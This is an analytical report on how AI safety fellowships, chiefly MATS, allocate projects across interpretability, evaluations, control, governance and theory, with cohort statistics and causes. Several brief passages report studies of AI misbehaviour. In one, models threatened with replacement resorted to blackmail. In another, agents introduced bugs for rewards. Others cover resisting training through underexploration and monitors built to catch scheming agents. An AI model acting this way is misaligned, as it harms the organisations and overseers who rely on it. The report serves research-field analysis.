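# The concentration of AI safety fellowship projects on mechanistic interpretability and evaluations

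## How AI safety fellowships work and what fellows research

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. An AI safety fellowship is a short, funded placement in which a newcomer to the field (the fellow) carries out a research project under an experienced researcher (the mentor). Many of these projects fall into two areas, mechanistic interpretability and evaluations. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the internal features and computations that produce a model's behaviour. In evaluations, they test what a model can do or tends to do. People in the field disagree about why so many fellows work in these two areas and whether programmes should direct some of them to other areas.

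The largest technical programme is MATS, which began as the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars program and is now called Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. MATS counted 631 alumni in 2026 and planned its summer 2026 cohort, its largest until then, for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It has published more about its cohorts than most programmes have, so much of the evidence on what fellows study comes from MATS itself.

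### What a fellowship provides

A fellow gets a stipend, money for experiments, a desk and regular time with a mentor. The winter 2027 cohort at MATS runs full time for twelve weeks from 19 January, mainly in Berkeley and London, and pays $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. The budget for running and training models is up to $16,000 a month for technical work and $8,000 for other work. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS research managers also meet most fellows weekly and help when a project stalls.

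Twelve weeks is short for a research project, and some cohorts get less time. The autumn cohort that MATS added in 2026, when it moved to three cohorts a year, lasts ten weeks. Fellows usually scope a project with their mentor in the early weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS bases its decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far, and about three-quarters of fellows continue. MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. A fellow may therefore still be working the following winter on a topic agreed in January, although MATS expects fellows to work much more autonomously by then.

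MATS admits about 4–7% of applicants, who range from undergraduates to industry professionals. Experience in machine learning helps, but many fellows have come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished the program before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Fellows' research topics matter mainly because most fellows stay in the field. The 75% figure isn't broken down by research area, so it doesn't show how many kept working on the topic they started with.

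### The order of choices at MATS

MATS sorts its research into broad tracks, each containing several streams. A stream is a mentor or mentor team and their fellows, working together on a shared research agenda. An agenda is a line of research with its own questions, methods and explanation of how it would reduce risk from AI.

MATS fills these streams through a series of choices that it called a "chain of trust" when describing how it selected mentors for its winter 2024–25 cohort. Staff pick a panel of outside advisers, who rate the researchers applying to be mentors. MATS uses the ratings to decide whom to accept and how many fellows each mentor may take. Mentors then select their fellows, who often choose their specific projects. MATS says it uses this arrangement because its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety.

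MATS applicants first apply to one or more tracks. Those who advance apply to particular streams within those tracks and rank the ones they would like to join. Mentors review the applications, often with interviews and work tests, and rank the applicants. MATS then makes offers through a matching process that uses both rankings.

The project is decided last, and fellows' say in it varies a good deal. On the MATS programme page, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks say they will assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". A mentor in AI control offers several projects and will also hear fellows' own ideas. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, discusses his current research with fellows and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. In the stream led by Anthropic researchers, mentors pitch projects at an opening session,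 and fellows have about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. In all four cases, fellows choose within the mentor's agenda.

The mix of projects depends heavily on the mix of mentors. In a hypothetical cohort of 100 places, interpretability mentors might have 30 and agency theorists 5. If every stream fills, about 30 fellows will work on interpretability and about 5 on agency, even if half the applicants wanted to do theory. Applicants' preferences affect who gets the places and how competitive they are, but have little effect on how many places each area has, unless a mentor cannot find enough suitable people or the programme considers demand when it picks mentors.

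A fellow's project topic is harder to predict from their stream when the stream is broad. The Anthropic-led stream at MATS spans control, oversight, model internals, model welfare and security, so a fellow in it could work on any of these. Even a mentor known for one field may supervise varied projects. Neel Nanda, who is known for interpretability and has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, now tells applicants that a project may involve looking deep inside a model or simply reading and editing its written reasoning, depending on the problem. Counting every fellow under their mentor's field will therefore misclassify some of them.

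### The research areas

Mechanistic interpretability is part of interpretability, the wider effort to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, is an example of what newcomers can do in a few months. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, built open-source tools for making attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a partial map of the steps a model took internally to produce a particular output. A researcher generates the graph, labels its parts and forms a hypothesis about what a given internal feature contributes, then tests the hypothesis by changing the feature's value and running the model again. According to Anthropic, outside researchers can use the tools to do all of this on supported models.

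Evaluations can test a model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. In another project from the same programme, fellows placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where each model could send emails and read sensitive information without supervision. They gave each model a reason to misbehave, such as news that it would be replaced or a conflict between its goals and the company's, and observed what it did. Anthropic reports that models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Other evaluations measure ability rather than inclination. For example, one current stream at MATS tests models for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and materials science.

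Oversight and control research studies how to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they could do if they were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic defines scalable oversight as developing ways to keep models helpful and honest even once they surpass human intelligence in various domains. Control research assumes that the model may be working against its overseers and looks for safeguards that would work even if it is. One group of MATS fellows trains monitors to catch a scheming AI agent, using only what can be seen from outside the model. Their mentor plans to train an attacking system against the monitor next, with each improving in response to the other.

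Agent foundations researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study what an agent is, how an ideal one would reason, and when people would be justified in trusting one. The work is theoretical and more likely to produce a definition or a proof than an experiment. Demski tells MATS applicants that their fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill, though someone excellent at one and weak at the other could still get by. In its 2024–25 cohort, MATS placed agent foundations in a track called "agency", together with research on cooperation between AI systems and on how machines could learn human values.

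Technical governance supplies the tools needed to make AI rules work. For instance, a law that applies above some level of computing power is hard to enforce if nobody can measure how much a developer has used. ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the programme page of a fellowship in Cambridge, lists topics including compute governance, auditing, technical standards and hardware that lets outsiders verify a developer's claims.

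These categories overlap, which makes projects harder to count. Anthropic files the simulated-company experiment under "model organisms", its term for controlled demonstrations of misalignment, but MATS has grouped demonstrations of dangerous behaviour with evaluations and would count the same project there. Arthur Conmy's stream at MATS builds benchmarks to test whether interpretability techniques beat simpler methods, work that could reasonably go in either category. The 2024–25 MATS cohort had separate tracks for interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control. MATS now combines all three in its largest track, Empirical, which it defines by the use of machine-learning experiments "more than by any single research agenda". The sizes of current MATS tracks therefore can't be used to count interpretability or evaluations projects.

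### Other programmes

MATS is one of at least seven sizeable programmes active in 2026, and several of the others give fellows a say in their topic earlier than MATS does. ERA, whose next ten-week fellowship starts in Cambridge on 18 January 2027, takes fellows in technical safety, governance and technical governance. It admits people first, then develops project ideas with them and finds suitable mentors. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives fellows even more say. According to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks surveying the field before choosing their own topic with a supervisor's input. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* announces a parallel fellowship in Washington during the same months, which concentrates on American policy.

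The PIBBSS Fellowship brings in researchers from other disciplines, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, to work on topics where their subject overlaps with AI safety. The organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence but keeps the old name for the fellowship. PIBBSS scheduled its first winter cohort, of about 20 people, for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, following a summer 2026 cohort in London.

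SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, so it reaches students and professionals who could not leave their studies or jobs for three months. Participants typically work 5 to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects across safety, governance, security and biosecurity, and SPAR called it the largest round of any AI safety fellowship to date. Kairos, which runs SPAR, did not expect to hold another round before the autumn.

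Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and its technical fellows work on alignment, control, evaluations and scalable oversight. The programme also covers strategy and governance, for which Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 34 mentors, compared with 11 for empirical research.

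The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities. Over 35% of past fellows have gone on to full-time safety work at Anthropic. The programme no longer focuses only on safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort due to start in January 2027, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems.

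Because the programmes' formats differ so much, what explains the mix of projects at one may not explain it at another. The supply of mentors probably matters a lot at MATS and in the Anthropic programme, where fellows choose from what mentors offer, and less at GovAI, where fellows propose their own topics.

### Three meanings of "concentrated"

People who call fellowship research concentrated may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

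In the plainest sense, concentration means that interpretability and evaluations have a large share of the projects. Anyone with a categorized list of projects can check this, but the share depends on what the total includes. Suppose that 30 of 100 fellows work on interpretability and 40 work on governance. Interpretability then has 30% of all fellows but 50% of the 60 technical fellows. Counting mentors, projects or months of work would give different shares, because streams differ in size and some fellows stay a year longer than others.

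A stronger claim is that mechanistic interpretability and evaluations make up a larger share of fellowship work than of AI safety research as a whole. Supporting it requires deciding who belongs to the wider field and counting them using the same categories and unit. If 45% of fellows and 45% of established researchers worked in these two areas, fellowships would reflect the field's existing mix, and the causes of the concentration should be sought in the field rather than in the programmes.

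Counting projects cannot establish that the share on mechanistic interpretability and evaluations is larger than it should be, which is the claim with consequences for policy. A programme supports the best mix of agendas when moving a fellow from any area to any other would not be expected to reduce risk further. Deciding whether a programme has too many fellows in one area therefore requires judging what an additional researcher would achieve in each area, how likely each agenda is to work at all, how much others are already doing, and whether a beginner with twelve weeks and an available mentor could make progress. The same judgements are needed before calling a small area neglected, because an agenda is neglected only if it gets less work than its expected value warrants, and some agendas may warrant little.

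The wider field is also an unreliable standard for the best mix of projects, because it may itself be badly balanced. Fellowships also train people for work they will do later. Garg counts projects at four programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published on 2 December 2026, and describes each project as a kind of bet and the whole set as a sign of where the field is betting on training its next researchers. On that view, a programme has good reason to depart from today's mix whenever it expects the field to need different skills in a few years, and the dispute is partly about what those skills will be.

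## Project counts from programme reports, 2023 to 2026

MATS has reported what its fellows work on since summer 2023, but it has rarely used the same measure twice. Its early figures come from retrospectives on each cohort and from staff answers to readers' questions. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) put the fellows' 71 research posters online, grouped by track but without totals. For winter 2026, MATS (2026) gave the number of posters in each track. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, also read out percentages, probably for the same winter cohort, in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

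### The MATS series

| Cohort | Unit counted | Interpretability | Evaluations | Other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects, some in several categories | About 20% (mechanistic only) | About 33% (with demonstrations) | Not given here |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% (with demonstrations) | Oversight and control 17% |
| Summer 2024, as planned | Fellows' research | 35% | 17% (with demonstrations) | Oversight and control 27% |
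| Summer 2025 | 71 posters | 15% | 20% | Oversight and control 30%, agency 13%, governance 11%, security 11% |
| Winter 2026, as spoken | Mentors or fellows (unclear) | 26% | 27% | Oversight and control 18%, agency 12%, governance 10%, security 9% |
| Winter 2026 | 54 posters | 31% | 11% | Oversight and control 24%, governance 15%, agency 11%, security 7% |
| Summer 2026 | 34 streams, Empirical track only | 8 streams | 11 streams | Oversight and control 13, security 2, other 1 |

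Interpretability and evaluations together made up 62% of fellows' research in winter 2023–24, 35% of posters in summer 2025 and 43% of posters in winter 2026. In summer 2023, a project could fall under several categories, so the two areas' combined share of final projects was between a third, if every mechanistic interpretability project was also an evaluation or demonstration, and 53%, if none was.

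For summer 2024, MATS planned to cut interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%, while keeping evaluations at about the same share. By summer 2025, oversight and control was the largest track, with 21 posters compared with 11 for interpretability. Interpretability was the largest again the next winter, with 17 of 54, so it did not decline steadily after the planned cut.

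A poster count gives a solo project the same weight as a three-person project. Counting the 88 fellows named on the summer 2025 posters, instead of the posters themselves, changes the shares only slightly. Interpretability rises from 15% to 18%, oversight and control r 30% to 34%, and evaluations stay at about 19%.

Six posters outside the evaluations track present tests of model behaviour or tools for such tests. One, under security, benchmarks how profitably models can exploit blockchain contracts. Another, under oversight and control, describes a simulated code review with bonus rewards, in which AI agents introduced bugs at rates from 6.6% to 62.9% depending on the model. The other four cover a platform for evaluating agents, models' control over their written reasoning, models' ability to predict one another, and models' ability to resist training by exploring too little. Counting all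 six as evaluations would raise that track from 14 posters to 20, or 28% of all posters. MATS counted demonstrations with evaluations in 2023, so part of the apparent fall in the evaluations share from a third to a fifth may come from how MATS categorised the work.

Some posters would move in other directions. An evaluations poster on how models represent themselves relied on probing and activation steering, standard interpretability methods that read and alter a model's internal state. An interpretability poster looked for biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) using only simple language-model tools. MATS called its tracks coarse-grained in winter 2024–25. The later figures don't separate mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability work, so the series can't show whether it has shrunk.

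The two sets of figures for winter 2026 differ widely on evaluations. Kidd put the share at 27%, but it was 11% among the posters. Kidd introduced the percentages with "something like", and they add up to 102%. Kidd also mentioned having a chart that would be hard to show on a podcast, so it is unclear how much the numbers came from memory. It is also unclear whether the percentages count mentors, because the host had just asked about mentors but Kidd went on to compare how many "people" were doing evaluations and security.

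If Kidd meant fellows, about 23 of the 87 would have shared six posters, nearly four to a poster, but evaluations posters the previous summer averaged only 1.2 names each. Kidd was more likely counting mentors, or counting fellows under their mentor's main field. One mentor's fellows can work in several areas. In summer 2025, Joe Benton's fellows had posters under evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control. The poster count is therefore the better evidence of what fellows did.

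### Why one cohort has three interpretability figures

The three interpretability figures for Winter 2023–24 measure different things, so they may all be right. In its retrospective on that cohort, MATS reported that 52% of the closing presentations featured interpretability research, and that mechanistic interpretability alone made up 37%. The 44% in the table is the share of fellows' research.

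The 52% and 37% figures both count talks, but the 37% covers only mechanistic interpretability. If MATS used the same set of talks for both, about seven in ten interpretability talks featured mechanistic interpretability. The 52% and 44% figures both cover interpretability as a whole, but in different units. A talk can feature interpretability while being mainly about something else, and a talk by two fellows counts once.

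A critic of the programme could therefore quote 52% and a defender 37% for the same 63 fellows. The 44% figure best shows how MATS used its places. The comparable figure for mechanistic interpretability would be about 31%, if the seven-in-ten ratio held for research as well as talks. Much of this work came from Neel Nanda's stream. He supervised ten fellows that winter, over a third of the roughly 28 that 44% implies.

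### How evenly fellows are spread

The combined share of two areas leaves open how evenly the whole programme is spread. One measure of that is the effective number of tracks, meaning the number of equal-sized tracks that would be exactly as concentrated as the real ones. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the tracks' shares, the effective number is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Six equal tracks give 6, and a programme with everyone in one track gives 1.

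Kidd's percentages for winter 2026 add up to 102%. Dividing each by 1.02 so that they total 100% gives 26.5% for evaluations, 25.5% for interpretability, 17.6% for oversight and control, 11.8% for agency, 9.8% for governance and 8.8% for security. The squares of those shares, as decimals, add up to 0.197, and 1 divided by 0.197 is about 5.1. By this measure, the programme was about as evenly spread as one with five equal tracks, although evaluations and interpretability together held 52% of it, compared with the 33% that two of six equal tracks would hold.

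The effective number is 5.2 for the summer 2025 posters and 4.8 for the winter 2026 posters. Interpretability and evaluations made up 35% of the summer posters, barely above an equal share. By that count, the summer cohort was hardly concentrated in those two areas and leaned towards oversight and control instead.

The winter 2023–24 MATS cohort was more concentrated than those of 2025 and 2026. The three shares MATS gave for it leave 21% for everything else. The effective number was 3.3 if a single track held all of that 21%, and would approach 3.9 if many tiny tracks shared it. Even 3.9 is well below the figures for the two later years.

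These numbers depend on how MATS divides its tracks. Merging evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control into one track would lower the result for Kidd's percentages from 5.1 out of 6 to 1.9 out of 4. Splitting interpretability into two equal halves, one mechanistic and one not, would raise it to 6.1 out of 7. Neither change would alter any fellow's project. The measure is useful for comparing cohorts under the same headings, but close to meaningless for comparing programmes that use different ones.

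### The change of track names

MATS has since made almost the same merger by creating its Empirical track. Kidd explained that the new tracks reflect the type of process and person more than the theory of how the work reduces risk. Mathematical work on agents went into the Theory track, and the remaining tracks were Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance and Compute Infrastructure. Under this grouping, about 70% of the programme Kidd described would fall into a single track.

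MATS has not applied the change consistently. It sorted its March 2026 posters under the old headings, months after Kidd described the new ones, but it now uses the new names for its summer 2024 streams. MATS's *Summer 2025* refers to a "five-track structure", although that cohort's posters appeared under six headings. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) added two tracks, one for biosecurity and one for founding and field-building, for a total of seven. Tests of dangerous biological capabilities could now fall under either Empirical or Biosecurity, so anyone counting evaluations in future would have to check both.

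For summer 2026, a count of streams can partly substitute for a count of projects. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), part of a review of fellow selection that MATS (2026) released in May, regroups 34 empirical streams by agenda. It places 13 in control and oversight, 11 in dangerous-capability evaluations, 8 in interpretability, 2 in security and 1 in a miscellaneous group, with one stream appearing twice. The grouping leaves out Nanda, who runs a separate selection process, so it probably understates interpretability. Three of the 11 evaluations streams were borderline cases. The count also does not show how many fellows each stream took.

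Calculating those streams' share of the whole cohort requires the size of the Empirical track. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) breaks down the 126 people who received offers by the tracks they had selected, but applicants could select several. Of the 126, 107 had selected Empirical. The other four tracks drew 79 selections in total, so at least 47 people must have selected only Empirical. Assuming that people received offers only in tracks they had selected, Empirical accounted for between about 37% and 85% of offers. If all streams were also the same size, interpretability and evaluations had between 20% and 46% of the cohort, a range too wide to show whether their share rose or fell after winter.

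### Other programmes and the wider field

Comparable figures from other fellowships are scarce. SPAR's project total for spring 2026 combines all its areas, so the share for interpretability or evaluations can't be calculated from it. The total also counts projects on offer, which may differ from the projects people joined. AI Safety Camp (2024), a three-month online programme in which teams form around pre-selected projects, listed its early 2025 projects by category while still recruiting team members. A count of that list would show what project leaders proposed, but not how many people worked on each topic.

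The limited evidence suggests that MATS is not typical. In 2024, ERA planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance and technical governance. That left at most a third for interpretability and other technical safety work, though some technical governance projects, such as those on auditing, overlap with evaluations. Astra's current mentor lists also lean heavily towards strategy and governance. Applying the MATS percentages to fellowships in general would probably overstate the share of technical work.

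In its winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS put the whole field at about 500 technical AI safety researchers but did not break that total down by area. About 220 of them would have had to be working on interpretability to match its 44% share in the winter 2023–24 cohort.

Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that, by money and number of people, the field's main strategy is AI control, or more exactly building AI systems that are safe and capable enough to speed up alignment research. If so, the field may lean towards oversight and control, as the summer 2025 posters did. But interpretability and evaluations can both serve that strategy, so Kidd's description doesn't give each research area's share.

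The fellowships also partly shape the field's mix of research. A MATS cohort of about 60 equalled 12% of those 500 researchers, and MATS recognised that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could change the field's make-up. Even if the fellowships' mix matched the field's exactly, we could not tell from the match which had shaped the other.

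## Why projects cluster: evidence from applications, mentor selection and surveys

There are four common explanations for the large share of fellows in interpretability and evaluations: few mentors were available in other areas, these two areas suit short projects, they help fellows get jobs, and funders prefer them. The first is the best documented. It fits 2023 well, but by late 2024 MATS was turning away willing mentors in every track, so its choice of mentors mattered more than how many were available. The evidence for the other three is mostly testimony, and much of it applies equally well to oversight and control.

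### From too few mentors to too many

For summer 2023, MATS had 15 mentors and turned away only about two other people who wanted to mentor, despite a broad call. With so few to choose from, MATS had little control over the mix of research.

For winter 2024–25, by contrast, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places.

| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
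|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS accepted half of the applicants from the other four tracks (31 of 62). The numbers are small, and accepting five more interpretability mentors would have closed the gap, but the lower rate matches the cut MATS had already planned for summer 2024. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues had described mechanistic interpretability as relatively over-represented in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

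MATS also rejected 31 mentor applicants from outside interpretability, so a lack of other willing mentors cannot explain why 18 fellows went to interpretability, though a lack of others whom MATS rated highly enough might. MATS generally accepted applicants whom its advisers rated at least 7 out of 10 on average, and added some rated between 5 and 7 for variety. The published figures don't include ratings by track. The cohort ended up three fellows short of 80 because some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered and it could not bring in enough replacements.

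Selection shifted places between interpretability and evaluations more than it shifted them to other areas. Together, the two areas had 44% of mentor applicants, 39% of accepted mentors and 45% of fellows. Their share was higher among fellows than among accepted mentors mainly because interpretability mentors received more fellows each than mentors in any other track.

Simple favouritism by advisers towards their own fields doesn't fit the results for interpretability, the largest group of applicants. Of the 12 advisers, six worked on interpretability, six on control or red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), five on evaluations or demonstrations of misalignment, and only one on agent foundations. Most listed several fields, and they mostly rated applicants in areas they knew. Interpretability was as well represented on the panel as any other field, yet its applicants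 did worst. Favouritism could still have affected agent foundations, where a single specialist's opinion would carry a lot of weight. MATS itself worried about this kind of bias, which is partly why it kept some places for variety.

The surplus of mentors has since grown. MATS had 115 mentor applicants for summer 2025. Kidd told Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, that 275 people applied for the following summer and that MATS rejected about 80% of them. It accepted roughly the top tenth on advisers' ratings and rejected roughly the bottom 40%. About half of the accepted mentors came from the group in between, for which MATS considered past feedback on returning mentors and a list of agendas it wanted to boost. So MATS has some direct control over the mix of research in a recent cohort.

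### The search for governance mentors

Governance is the clearest case of a real shortage, at least until 2024. In the comments on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, Kidd wrote that MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023 and found one interested. It tried again that winter with little success. For the two 2024 programmes, it approached 25 people, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven who were interested.

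Kidd thought other fellowships, including those at GovAI, RAND and ERA, were already using most of the available mentors. Some governance researchers might also have been wary of a programme with "alignment" in its name and close ties to the Berkeley AI safety scene. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, accepted that governance mentors were harder to find but doubted that this was the full explanation. Akash thought that fellows' interests depended on how MATS chose its mentors and fellows, and that ERA had shown a programme could choose differently.

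The winter 2024–25 round, in which MATS turned down nine of fifteen governance applicants, gives Akash's view some support. By January 2026, Kidd was giving other reasons for the small governance share. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that the selection committee had tended to rate governance applicants relatively low, even though it included many governance researchers, and that governance research may be harder to do well. He also said MATS had never felt a need to favour governance beyond the committee's ratings, because larger governance programmes already existed. These reasons don't depend on how many governance mentors apply.

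### One large stream and its applicants

A single mentor can shift a cohort's figures considerably. Without Neel Nanda's ten fellows, interpretability would have made up about 33% of the winter 2023–24 cohort instead of 44%.

MATS also chose the size of Nanda's stream. It could not fund all the fellows its mentors wanted that winter, so its executives allocated places by estimating the value of one more fellow under each mentor. Rocket and colleagues explain that a fourth fellow with an experienced mentor might be worth more than a first with a novice, but that an eighth might be worth less. Nanda got ten fellows, so MATS must have thought his stream unusually valuable even at that size.

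Nanda also gave more than 30 people a grounding in mechanistic interpretability without taking them into his stream. Thirty candidates joined a month-long remote course, which ended in a two-week research sprint, and another 14 people audited it without being considered for a place. Some of those who didn't get a place presumably applied to other interpretability mentors later, although nobody seems to have counted how many.

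In spring 2024, Kidd wrote that interpretability attracted the most interest both from 1,331 applicants to MATS and from 54 potential mentors. Applicants' interest creates few places directly, but some fellows later become mentors, so a topic that is popular with applicants can have many mentors a few years later.

More recent application figures come from an unsigned analysis dated May 2026. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the table gives these numbers for summer 2026, without Nanda's stream:

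| Research area | Streams | People who applied to at least one | People ranked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |

Many people applied in more than one area, so the rows overlap. A companion page, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, lists 687 applicants who selected the Theory track and 445 who selected Policy & Strategy, again with overlap. These figures need caution because the first page's text and table don't always agree. The text describes control and oversight streams as strongly averse to mathematical skill, for example, but the table has a small positive number for them.

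### Short projects and quick feedback

Mechanistic interpretability suits a twelve-week project because a fellow can download a small open model, inspect every part of it and often test an idea about an internal feature in an afternoon. Many evaluations need only paid access to a model, a set of test cases and a way of scoring the answers. In either area, a modest result can be enough for a conference paper. By contrast, someone trying to define what an agent is may work for months before anyone can tell whether the definition is useful.

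Mentors often make this argument, but they have an interest in it, so what people do is more useful evidence. For his entrance test, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, making progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Kidd told Haimes that applicants come up with original hypotheses in that time. A field that newcomers can enter this quickly has an advantage in a short programme. David Dalrymple, who was mentoring work on provable safety in the same cohort, asked applicants for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a system that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance). That question tests what applicants already know, and perhaps no task in his field comparable to Nanda's could be done in ten hours.

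Conference deadlines also favour some topics. According to MATS, they are often important milestones and shape what fellows focus on. During the extension to the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows had a 22 May deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a 29 May deadline for a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, another machine-learning conference. The workshop gave interpretability fellows a second place to submit work within a week, although fellows in other areas may have had workshops of their own.

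Spending on computing is weaker evidence. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that most fellows used far less than the $12,000 computing budget then available to each. This fits the idea that fellows pick cheap projects, but his remark covers every research area, and theory costs even less than interpretability or evaluations.

Interpretability's share of MATS research fell by about two-thirds between winter 2023–24 and summer 2025, then doubled the following winter. Even allowing for the change of unit, shifts in the mix of mentors explain swings of that size more naturally than the field's difficulty for beginners, which can't have risen and then fallen so much within two years.

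Ease of research probably helps explain why so few fellows do theoretical rather than experimental work. In winter 2023–24, 8% of fellows worked on agent foundations and 3% on formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system will behave as required. But many oversight and control projects also offer quick experiments and publishable results, so ease can't explain why fellows would choose interpretability over control.

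The preference for quick feedback also comes from the programme itself. When a reader worried in 2023 that MATS was overfocusing on projects with clear feedback, Kidd replied that projects which frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value. MATS backed more speculative agendas mainly for what they might reveal and to diversify. Fellows in that cohort could therefore have ended up in projects with quick feedback even if they had no preference for it.

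### Publications and jobs

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most common obstacle. The share had fallen during the programme, whereas it had risen during the previous summer's programme. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects, changing direction less often and doing less work that they couldn't publish. If so, fellows adjust their projects to the job market. This doesn't establish that the job market leads them to choose interpretability and evaluations, since they can publish on control too.

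Before a career fair, 23 fellows from the same cohort said which organisations they would most like to see there, which gives some evidence of where they hoped to work. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top. Akash found this striking and suspected that most fellows could do more good elsewhere, for example at government AI safety institutes or METR, a non-profit that evaluates models.

Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged the bias, thought the preferences were reasonable. He argued that Anthropic was an excellent option for interpretability fellows and DeepMind a decent one, with few alternatives beyond Apollo Research and some academic groups. He thought METR and the government institutes were good places to work on evaluations, but said far fewer fellows worked in that area. Kidd also pointed out that the big AI companies had leading teams working on most fellows' research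 agendas.

Akash replied to Kidd that people probably want to join these companies because of their research, and also take up that research because they want to join the companies. The survey can't separate these two effects. Mentors had already chosen the fellows for particular agendas before they answered, and Kidd noted that this selection could explain why they wanted to continue with the same work. The survey asked only who should come to a fair, and well under half the cohort responded.

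Kidd reported that mentors gave 85% of fellows at least 6 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. A score of 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated by reducing AI risk but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a mentor at one of the big AI companies, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd thought that those mentors probably both attract more careerists and rate fellows more harshly. Career motives may well matter for a minority of fellows, but the comparison is by employer, so we can learn little from it about research areas.

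Employers seem to reward work on established agendas. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* draws on 31 interviews from winter and spring 2024 with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. The researchers most in demand were what Kidd calls iterators, people with good judgement who advance an existing line of research through experiments. Kidd later told Haimes that research lab leaders say they have more ideas than they can pursue and need people to carry them out.

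MATS conducted another 23 interviews in late 2025 and again found a strong preference for iterators. It also found that employers trusted a recommendation from a researcher they knew more than credentials, interviews or publications. A newcomer who wants a job therefore has good reason to join a well-known mentor on an established agenda, whatever the topic. This incentive may already be weakening, because most of the technical organisations interviewed expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. MATS picked the organisations itself and describes the report as a synthesis of impressions.

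According to the 2025 interviews, the leading AI companies mostly use their existing engineers to build safety measures into products, but will consider fellows with specific expertise, such as MATS's example of evaluating language models, for safety research jobs. This is the only detail in the interviews that favours either mechanistic interpretability or evaluations by name.

The job market can also influence fellows' research through the programme's choice of mentors, even if fellows never think about jobs. Kidd told Haimes that MATS uses alumni's jobs as one measure of its success. A programme that does this has some reason to favour mentors in fields that are hiring.

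### Funders' preferences

Kidd acknowledged in 2023 that funders' preferences influenced which mentors MATS chose. He said MATS largely agreed with those preferences but wanted a wider range of funders so that it could support more speculative research. This suggests that the existing funders were pulling MATS towards more established work. Rocket and colleagues write that funders' enthusiasm for a cohort's mentors also affected how much funding MATS received, and therefore how many fellows it could afford.

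Kidd told Haimes that in its early days, MATS discussed with its grant managers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) which kinds of research it would support. He then tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its decisions and to improve on that process, using a committee of experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted or would have consulted. He said the funder liked the system and gave MATS more money over time. Haimes suggested that MATS was choosing mentors to attract funding. Kidd rejected this, saying that MATS had not consulted Coefficient Giving about mentors for at least two and a half years.

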